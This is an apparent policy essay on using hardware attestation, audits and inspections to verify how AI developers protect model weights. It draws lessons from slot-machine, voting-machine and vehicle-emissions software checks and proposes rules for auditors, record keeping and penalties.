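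A manager can renew 40 accounts with one click. The code shows that the renewal took place, but not that anyone considered whether each account should be renewed. This evidence is still useful because skipped steps are probably more common than careless ones, and the regulator can focus its questions on how carefully the manager decided.

Developers can also write code that makes people more likely to think about a new image before it is accepted. For example, the key service could wait 24 hours after the second signature before accepting the image, and notify the security team in the meantime. A measurement can show that the code includes the delay and the notification, but not that anyone on the security team reads the notification.

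Some processes can't become code. A developer could hash its incident response plan, and the regulator would know that the plan hadn't changed since an auditor read it, but the hash wouldn't show whether the night shift would follow the plan.

### A theft in which every measurement passes

Suppose the developer has an approved program for sending models to new data centres. The program decrypts the weights in a TEE and re-encrypts them with the new site's public key. The key service requires two signatures for each transfer. An engineer who has taken a bribe uses the program as follows.

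| Step | What the evidence shows | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer requests a transfer and supplies a public key | A valid signature from an authorised account | The thief has the matching private key |
| A colleague approves the request | A second valid signature, from a different account | The colleague read only the title |
| The transfer machine starts | A genuine quote with the approved value, 11 | As shown |
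| The key service releases the data key | A complete, unaltered log entry | As shown |
| The program encrypts the weights again | No unencrypted copy outside the TEE | Only the thief can decrypt the new copy |
| The engineer copies the new file to a drive for shipping | An authorised person handling an encrypted file | The drive goes to the thief |

A thief can take a whole model even when all the attestation evidence is genuine and nobody has changed any software, forged a quote or left a machine out of the inventory.

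Other safeguards would also have missed it. Spina and colleagues consider an insider with valid credentials who tries to install a modified kernel or monitoring program. The platform vendor's reference values would expose that change, but this engineer installs nothing. A limit on outgoing data wouldn't have helped either, because the drive was carried out of the building.

More attestation could have stopped this theft. The program accepts any public key, which a good auditor should have objected to. If it accepted only keys generated inside attested machines whose chips are on an approved list, it would reject the thief's key. The engineer would then have to get the thief's chip onto the list, which again requires somebody's approval. If an outside auditor controls the list, the engineer has to deceive the auditor as well as a colleague. Attestation can therefore increase the number of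 people an insider has to deceive, and let the regulator choose some of them, but it will always depend on people who can be deceived.

An auditor might have found a warning sign in the tamper-evident log, which records when each request arrived and when each person signed. If the colleague had approved 400 requests in a row, typically within eight seconds, the auditor would have good reason to doubt that the second signature meant much. But the team might discuss requests in a meeting beforehand, so the auditor would have to ask.

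An auditor could also test the approvers by submitting false requests with obvious faults, which is a form of the integrity testing in measure 4.5(4). If an approver wrongly accepts one bad request in ten, the chance of their accepting at least one of 20 such requests is about 88% (1 − 0.9^20).

### Evidence from outside the machines

For the claims that attestation can't reach, a regulator has to use older methods. Most of them reveal more than a quote does.

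| Subject | Evidence that bears on it | What it could give a thief |
|---|---|---|
| People | Vetting records, interviews, integrity tests | Names of people with access, and their debts or grievances |
| Networks | Penetration tests, cable inspections, configuration records | A map of the network and its weak points |
| Processes | Approval records, incident records, drills | What triggers an alarm, and how long the response takes |
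| Premises | Unannounced inspections, cameras, door records | Floor plans and guards' routines |
| Suppliers | Purchase records, destructive tests of sample parts | Which suppliers to infiltrate |

Interviews are good at revealing the difference between written policy and what staff actually do. An auditor who separately asks five engineers what happens after an alert will quickly learn whether they all know the procedure. Baker and colleagues point out that people who are hiding something may contradict each other, but that the method's success depends on how well they lie. It works best when many people would have to keep the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini.

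Because developing models takes many people, interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers are fairly strong evidence against company-wide deception. If nobody at a developer reads the security alerts, dozens of employees probably know. Interviews are much weaker evidence against theft, because a thief may need only one insider. Baker and colleagues also note that automation could reduce the number of people needed, leaving fewer to interview.

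Interviews can reveal fairly little secret information if both sides agree on a narrow list of questions. Vetting files are more sensitive, because a foreign intelligence service could use them to choose whom to blackmail. An auditor could read a sample of the files on the developer's premises and report only how many were complete.

Penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, are the best evidence about forgotten links, since the testers look for what the developer's own records leave out. A successful break-in proves that a route exists, but a failed attempt proves much less, because the testers may have had two weeks while a state attacker has years. Until the developer has fixed everything in the test report, it is probably the most useful document a thief could steal. The regulator rarely needs the details and could receive only the number of serious findings, the testers'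 terms of reference and the dates of the fixes.

Site inspections can borrow methods from nuclear safeguards. Baker and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency checks facilities for hidden rooms and pipes during construction. It also uses tamper-evident cameras, and inspectors could check similar cameras on site so that the footage never leaves the building. For suppliers, Brundage and colleagues suggest destroying a sample of the hardware to look for tampering. This gives some evidence about the batch but cannot show for certain whether the parts still in use have been tampered with.

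Checking such claims costs money and requires companies to give up some secrecy. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. A second-level audit takes months and includes staff interviews in several departments. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that it would cost $1 million or more. It could find negligence and gaps between policy and practice, but not a long-running effort to conceal something. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

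Brundage and colleagues include hardware attestation only at their fourth level, alongside unannounced inspections, short-notice interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. In January 2026, they considered that level infeasible but thought it might become possible in late 2027 if investment began soon. A regulator could reasonably use attestation earlier for the narrower job of checking a weight store, but their list supports using it to supplement inspections and interviews rather than replace them.

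Some of the loss of secrecy is avoidable. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors examine different parts of the company. The person who reads the vetting files then never sees the network map, so a thief who compromises one auditor gets only some of the confidential information. But an auditor who sees only one part is more likely to miss a problem that spans two, so a lead auditor has to see enough of each to connect them.

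An AI "auditor in a box" could read the approval and incident records, and Baker and colleagues point out that the developer could wipe its memory afterwards. But it couldn't trace a cable through a ceiling or notice that a guard lets in people they recognize without checking their badges.

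## What would a regulator need before relying on attestation?

Even for claims that attestation can support, a regulator needs people and rules to handle the evidence. Gaming and election officials have checked software by its hash for years, and car engines report a similar number. These checks mostly lack attestation's hardware signatures, but officials have already had to decide who holds the reference values and what to do about a mismatch, and most of the problems that arose had little to do with cryptography.

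### Slot machines

Changing a slot machine's program can be very profitable, so gaming regulators approve each program before casinos may use it. GLI's *Gaming Authentication Terminal* (2023), a white paper from a testing laboratory, describes how regulators then check a machine. A regulator's computer connects to the machine by cable and checks that the machine's software signatures match those GLI generated when it certified the software.

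Some regulators keep the reference values themselves. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Nevada Gaming Device Approval Status Database* (2008) announced a free program that hashes a game and looks up its approval status. According to the Washington State Gambling Commission's *EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads*, the commission records SHA-1 and MD5 hashes when it approves software, and its engineers wrote the checking tool. Researchers can construct two files with the same SHA-1 hash or the same MD5 hash, though matching both at once is much harder. A regulator should therefore avoid writing a particular hash function into law.

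*Verification of Critical Game Software*, from Ontario's gaming regulator (the AGCO), requires a check just before startup, at regular intervals during operation, and whenever the operator or the regulator demands one. For slot machine servers, the AGCO's *Self-Authentication of Gaming Software on the Server* requires a failed check to trigger a notice and a report listing the date, time, outcome and invalid program. The AGCO also requires gaming devices to return hashes or CRCs to a monitoring system on request. A CRC is a checksum that catches accidental errors, but anyone can construct a file with a chosen CRC, so a regulator of weight stores shouldn't accept CRCs.

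Equipment used to check a machine can also be used to tamper with it. Ronald Harris worked for Nevada's gaming regulator, whose agents used laptops to check slot machines. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*, Harris wrote a program for those laptops that installed cheating code whenever an agent connected to a machine. The machine then paid a jackpot after a certain sequence of coins. A regulator's verifier should therefore be unable to change the developer's machines. It only needs to send a nonce and receive evidence.

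### Voting machines

The Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026), a training course for county officials, explains that a testing laboratory generates "trusted hashes" of certified voting software. The federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC) passes them to the state, which gives them to the counties. The counties compare the trusted hashes with hashes from their own equipment.

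In 2020, a state examiner found that a voting system's hash check could pass without comparing anything. Mechler (2020) reports in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0* that he forgot to copy the file of trusted hashes onto the drive, but the vendor's script still reported a match. The comparison tool had printed an error because the file was missing, but the script ignored errors and reported a match whenever the tool listed no differences.

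Mechler found two other problems. Staff of the vendor, ES&S, had been running the checks for their customers. The instructions for the computers that manage elections were to create the reference hashes right after the first installation. That procedure would detect later changes, but not an initial installation of the wrong software.

Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* reports that ES&S denied its technicians ran the hash checks. It also describes mismatches that ES&S had told counties to ignore. Some updated machines still had an old image file with a different copyright date, and ES&S counted this "expected" mismatch as a match. State officials objected that a county couldn't tell an old image from a malicious file in its place. The testing laboratories later agreed that the old image was harmless.

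The officials were right about the procedure, even though the file turned out to be harmless. ES&S could have added the old image's hash to the approved list, so that a county would accept either known version and nothing else. An insider who knew the file was being ignored would know where to hide malicious code.

In 2008, the U.S. Government Accountability Office advised the EAC to create a protocol for testing vendors' checking tools. Zero Day reports that the EAC still had no plans to do so four years later. A regulator that relies on attestation should regularly give its verifier bad inputs, such as a missing reference file, an old nonce and an altered measurement, and confirm that it rejects each one.

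Mechler still recommended certifying the system, but refused to recommend future versions without substantial improvements. By 2024 the check worked, according to the examiners' reports published with Hurley's *ECO 1167 related to ES&S Voting System* (2024). Five files were on a list of known mismatches, including one that records the installation time and so differs on every machine. One examiner complained that ES&S still supplied reference hashes on its own disc.

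Appel and Greenhalgh raise a more basic objection in *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*. Hacked software can report the expected hash. Attestation protects against this fairly well, unless someone attacks the hardware. Appel and Greenhalgh would rather audit a random sample of paper ballots, which can expose a wrong count whatever the software reports. For a weight store, the closest substitute for paper ballots is probably an independent record of outgoing data.

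### Car engines and the Volkswagen case

Emission rules in the United States require a car's engine computer to report a "calibration verification number", a checksum of its software and settings. An inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the manufacturer's value. This helps catch owners who have altered the software to get more power.

Volkswagen's cars had software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emission controls on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that researchers at West Virginia University raised the first doubts in 2014, after an independent analysis of emissions from cars in use. Engineers at the California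 Air Resources Board (CARB) then identified the software.

It isn't clear whether anyone compared the checksums of these cars before the scandal, so the case doesn't prove that the cheating software passed an identity check. A pass wouldn't have been surprising, though, because Volkswagen installed the software deliberately, and a reference value calculated from that software would have matched. An identity check is good at catching changes that the manufacturer didn't approve. To catch a manufacturer that cheats, somebody has to examine the software or test the product outside the expected test conditions.

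### FedRAMP 20x

The U.S. government has started to collect security evidence in a form that software can check. FedRAMP, its programme for approving the cloud services that agencies use, began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in 2025. Cloud companies used to submit long written descriptions of their security controls. Under 20x, they show they meet a set of Key Security Indicators, using machine-readable evidence and automated checks where possible. Independent assessors review the results.

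A regulator of frontier AI could borrow FedRAMP 20x's format, so that every developer's evidence has the same structure and software can flag what has changed since yesterday. But FedRAMP 20x doesn't depend on hardware attestation, and much of its evidence comes from the cloud company's own management tools, which a dishonest administrator could alter. Cloud companies that want government customers also have a strong reason to cooperate with FedRAMP, an advantage that AI regulators mostly lack.

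### Who should run the verifier?

| | Developer verifies itself and reports | Licensed auditor runs the verifier | Regulator runs the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low, since the developer decides what counts as a failure | Fairly high, if the developer can't choose or dismiss the auditor freely | High, though the regulator's own staff may be careless or corrupt |
| Cost | Lowest, since the developer may need a verifier anyway | Probably $1 million a year or more for each developer, as part of a wider audit | Similar work, but the public pays unless the regulator charges fees |
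| Exposure of secrets | Nothing new leaves the company | The auditor may hold several developers' security details | One government office may hold every developer's |

The first arrangement adds little to a written assurance, as the ES&S case suggests. The third is attractive in principle, but a regulator would have to compete with developers for engineers, and its network would become an obvious target for attackers.

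I think the second is the best default, with two changes. The regulator should hold its own copy of the reference values, much as Texas does, so that neither the developer nor the auditor can quietly replace them. It should also be able to send a nonce to any machine itself, without warning. Neither change requires the regulator to see the configuration behind the hashes, since there are ways to hide it.

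The developer still needs its own verifier, because the key service must release or refuse a key within seconds. That verifier protects the weights, while the auditor's verifier produces the evidence for the regulator. The Texas rules on hashing software would suit the auditor's verifier. Under the Texas Secretary of State's *Logic and Accuracy Testing* (2023), the software must come from an independent source and be able to run offline, and should preferably be open source.

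Auditors have their own conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' pay to be independent of the result, and they want cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. They also note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were frontier developers paying equal fees would need at least seven of them to stay under 15%. There may not be that many, so the work would probably go to larger firms with other clients, or the regulator would have to assign and pay the auditor.

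### How often should the auditor check?

An annual check leaves a long gap in which software could be changed. In one lottery fraud case, someone allegedly installed code in a random number generator after a security firm audited it. The ABA Journal reports an investigator's claim that on three days of the year the code used an algorithm known to Eddie Tipton, one of the accused. Checking the winning numbers from any other day might have revealed nothing odd, but a fresh hash of the software could have exposed the added code.

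Ontario's three occasions for checking would also work for a weight store. The key service checks each machine at startup, before releasing a key. The auditor collects evidence at regular intervals, perhaps every hour, and the regulator can demand more at any time. The developer needs to check far more often than the auditor to interrupt a theft, but the auditor is only testing whether the developer keeps its promises.

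Attestation also makes it practical to check every machine. Texas law requires counties to test ten devices of each type before an election, or 5% of them if that is fewer. A county with 60 devices therefore tests three. If someone has altered one of the 60, the county has a 5% chance of finding it. If six are altered, the chance of finding at least one is about 28%.

### What happens after a failed check?

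The Texas Secretary of State advises counties with a mismatch to confirm that they have the right reference file, ask for a new copy if necessary, repeat the steps, and then contact the vendor or the state. This is sensible, because most mismatches are probably mistakes. But a machine with a mismatch in a weight store may be leaking weights, so it should lose access to the keys, and preferably to the network, while someone investigates.

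Updates will cause many of the mismatches. If 200 machines each have a 0.5% chance of a false alarm on a given day, the auditor can expect one a day. Staff who see false alarms that often will start to assume that every mismatch is harmless.

The auditor and the developer should agree beforehand on what can explain a mismatch. The auditor would close the resulting alarm automatically only if the new measurement exactly matched an update that the developer had registered in advance. Every other alarm would need a written explanation within, say, 24 hours, approved by someone other than the engineer who made the change. The regulator needs to see only the number of alarms, the time taken to resolve them, and any that remain unexplained.

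Some files, like the installation log in the ES&S system, differ on every machine, so the verifier can't keep a list of approved hashes for them. The measured software could instead confirm that such a file contains only a date and time in the expected format, which is safer than skipping it.

### Staff and money

Processing the reports should take little computing power. A weight store with 200 eight-GPU servers, each producing nine reports an hour, would send 43,200 reports a day. At 13 milliseconds per report, a laptop would process them all in under ten minutes, though GPU reports and long event logs may take longer.

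Most of the money would go to staff who review new images, investigate alarms and keep the lists of firmware versions up to date. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that even their most limited audit of an AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That audit relies heavily on the company's own statements and doesn't include hardware attestation.

Regulators would also need training. A slide in the Texas course for officials gives the length of a SHA-256 hash as 32 characters, but the example beside it has 64. The hash is 32 bytes long, and each byte is written as two characters. The mistake is harmless if a computer compares the hashes, but it suggests that the people who have to use this material are unfamiliar with it.

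Small regulators could share the work. In a comment on Appel and Greenhalgh's post, Douglas Jones, a former chair of Iowa's board of voting machine examiners, recalls suggesting that small counties share an election office so they could afford experts. Nobody took up the idea. California, New York and Illinois will soon regulate many of the same developers, and building a separate verifier for each state would be wasteful.

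### Keeping evidence for a later dispute

A regulator would need the auditor to keep more than the verdicts from attestation checks. Suppose someone discovers in 2029 that a model was stolen in 2027. The developer cites a year of passed checks, but the regulator suspects that the verifier was faulty. If the auditor kept only the verdicts, nobody can settle the dispute, because a pass from a faulty verifier looks the same as a pass from a working one.

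To repeat an old check, the auditor needs the original signed evidence, the nonce, the event log, the certificates and revocation lists from that day, the reference values, and the verifier's policy and software version. An outside party should also timestamp the collection. If a chip's signing key leaks in 2028, an earlier timestamp shows that the evidence existed before the leak, but it can't rule out an earlier theft of the key.

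Texas keeps its test records in sealed containers for 22 months. That would be too short for the example above, and five years seems more reasonable. A leak of such an archive would be dangerous, since an attacker could learn a lot about the developer's defences from old logs. The developer could keep the archive and send the regulator only a hash of each day's records, much as Cankaya proposes for network traffic.

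Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should, like financial auditors, draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A regulator could apply the same rule to missing records, because otherwise a developer with something to hide would do better to lose its records than to hand them over.

### Penalties for a false record

A regulator should penalize false records much more heavily than failed checks. A large fine for every failed check would give a developer a reason to attest fewer machines or loosen the policy, so a failure that the developer reports and repairs on time should normally carry no penalty. Forging evidence, relaying it from another machine, or knowingly leaving machines out should carry a heavy penalty.

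Existing fines may be too small to deter cheating. California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If a developer would save $20 million by not securing its research cluster properly, and had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $80 million to remove the incentive.

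The total could reach that level if each day's false record counted as a separate violation, but it's unclear whether a court would count them that way. A statute could settle this in advance, and could also require a named executive to certify the inventory of machines each quarter, with personal liability for knowingly lying. Individuals may fear prison more than a company fears a fine, and Harris went to prison for a slot machine fraud that paid out at least $42,000.

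### How ready is the technology?

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). In January 2026, they gave dates for the top two, assuming that significant investment would start soon.

| Level | Duration | What the audit could detect | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually weeks | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice | Early to mid-2026 |
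| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Possibly late 2027 |

Hardware attestation appears only at AAL-4, but much of what it catches best is the kind of negligence that an AAL-2 audit looks for, such as unpatched servers and forgotten debug settings. Another AAL-4 method, hiring attackers to try to fool the verification system itself, would be useful at every level.

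*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Using TEEs to prove to a regulator what a developer's AI workload did gets the third rating, "requires R&D". Remote attestation tied to a chip licence is rated "near-term" if it builds on existing commercial products, but "requires R&D" if it has to resist a state with physical access. Physical inspection is rated "currently deployable".

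The April rating for TEEs looks somewhat too pessimistic for a weight store. It rests partly on the claim that confidential computing doesn't yet work across several GPUs, but Pour Demain has since audited a large model on eight GPUs in confidential mode. Proving which image received a key is also much easier than proving what happened during a whole training run.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rates attested inference in a TEE as near-term, or roughly two to three years away, and attributes the delay to vendors' product decisions instead of missing technology. Of the twelve combinations of attacker role and skill in the study, attested inference is adequate against two, partly effective against six and inadequate against one. The other three don't apply. None of the study's 20 mechanisms is adequate when the company running the model has the capabilities of a state. The ratings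 are mostly one person's judgement, although a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

### Should the law require attestation?

If product decisions are the main obstacle, a legal requirement could remove it. Chip makers and cloud companies would have a reason to finish the tools, and developers that already use attested key release would no longer have a cost that their competitors avoid.

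Opponents can reply that a mandate would produce box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues warn of this for AI audits in general, and Zero Day found no sign that the voting laboratories did more than confirm that the vendor had submitted a checking tool. A developer could meet a badly written rule through the easy task of attesting hundreds of storage servers, and leave the key service and its backups unexamined. Security staff might also spend their time on clean reports instead of more urgent work, such as limiting how much data can leave the research cluster.

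A better rule would reduce the problem by letting the auditor, rather than the developer, choose which machines to examine. The auditor could also ask the developer to start an unapproved image on a test machine to see whether the key service refuses it. Such a test is much harder to pass by producing paperwork. The rule would still depend on the auditor being competent and willing to displease a client.

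The other main objection is that a mandate would entrench AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. If the law required evidence in the form their chips produce today, a new chip maker would have to copy that form before selling to frontier developers. Developers also use chips designed by Google and Amazon, which a rule written around NVIDIA's reports might exclude. Hardware can also lock in old cryptography. Ansari notes that when a cryptographic method built into a chip becomes obsolete, the owner may have to replace the chip.

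The usual approach is to specify the required result and leave the technology open, as the EU's Code of Practice does by accepting substitutes for attested TEEs. This protects competition, but it lets developers argue that something weaker is equivalent. The regulator could settle such arguments by having an auditor secretly alter the software on a test machine. The substitute should reveal the change at least as reliably as attestation would.

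I would start with a narrow requirement covering the key service, its release policy and the machines that receive keys for released models. For the first year, developers would be liable for false records but not for failed checks. Research clusters would be exempt until someone had shown that attestation works there. In the meantime, the regulator would rely on output limits and inspections to protect the newest models.
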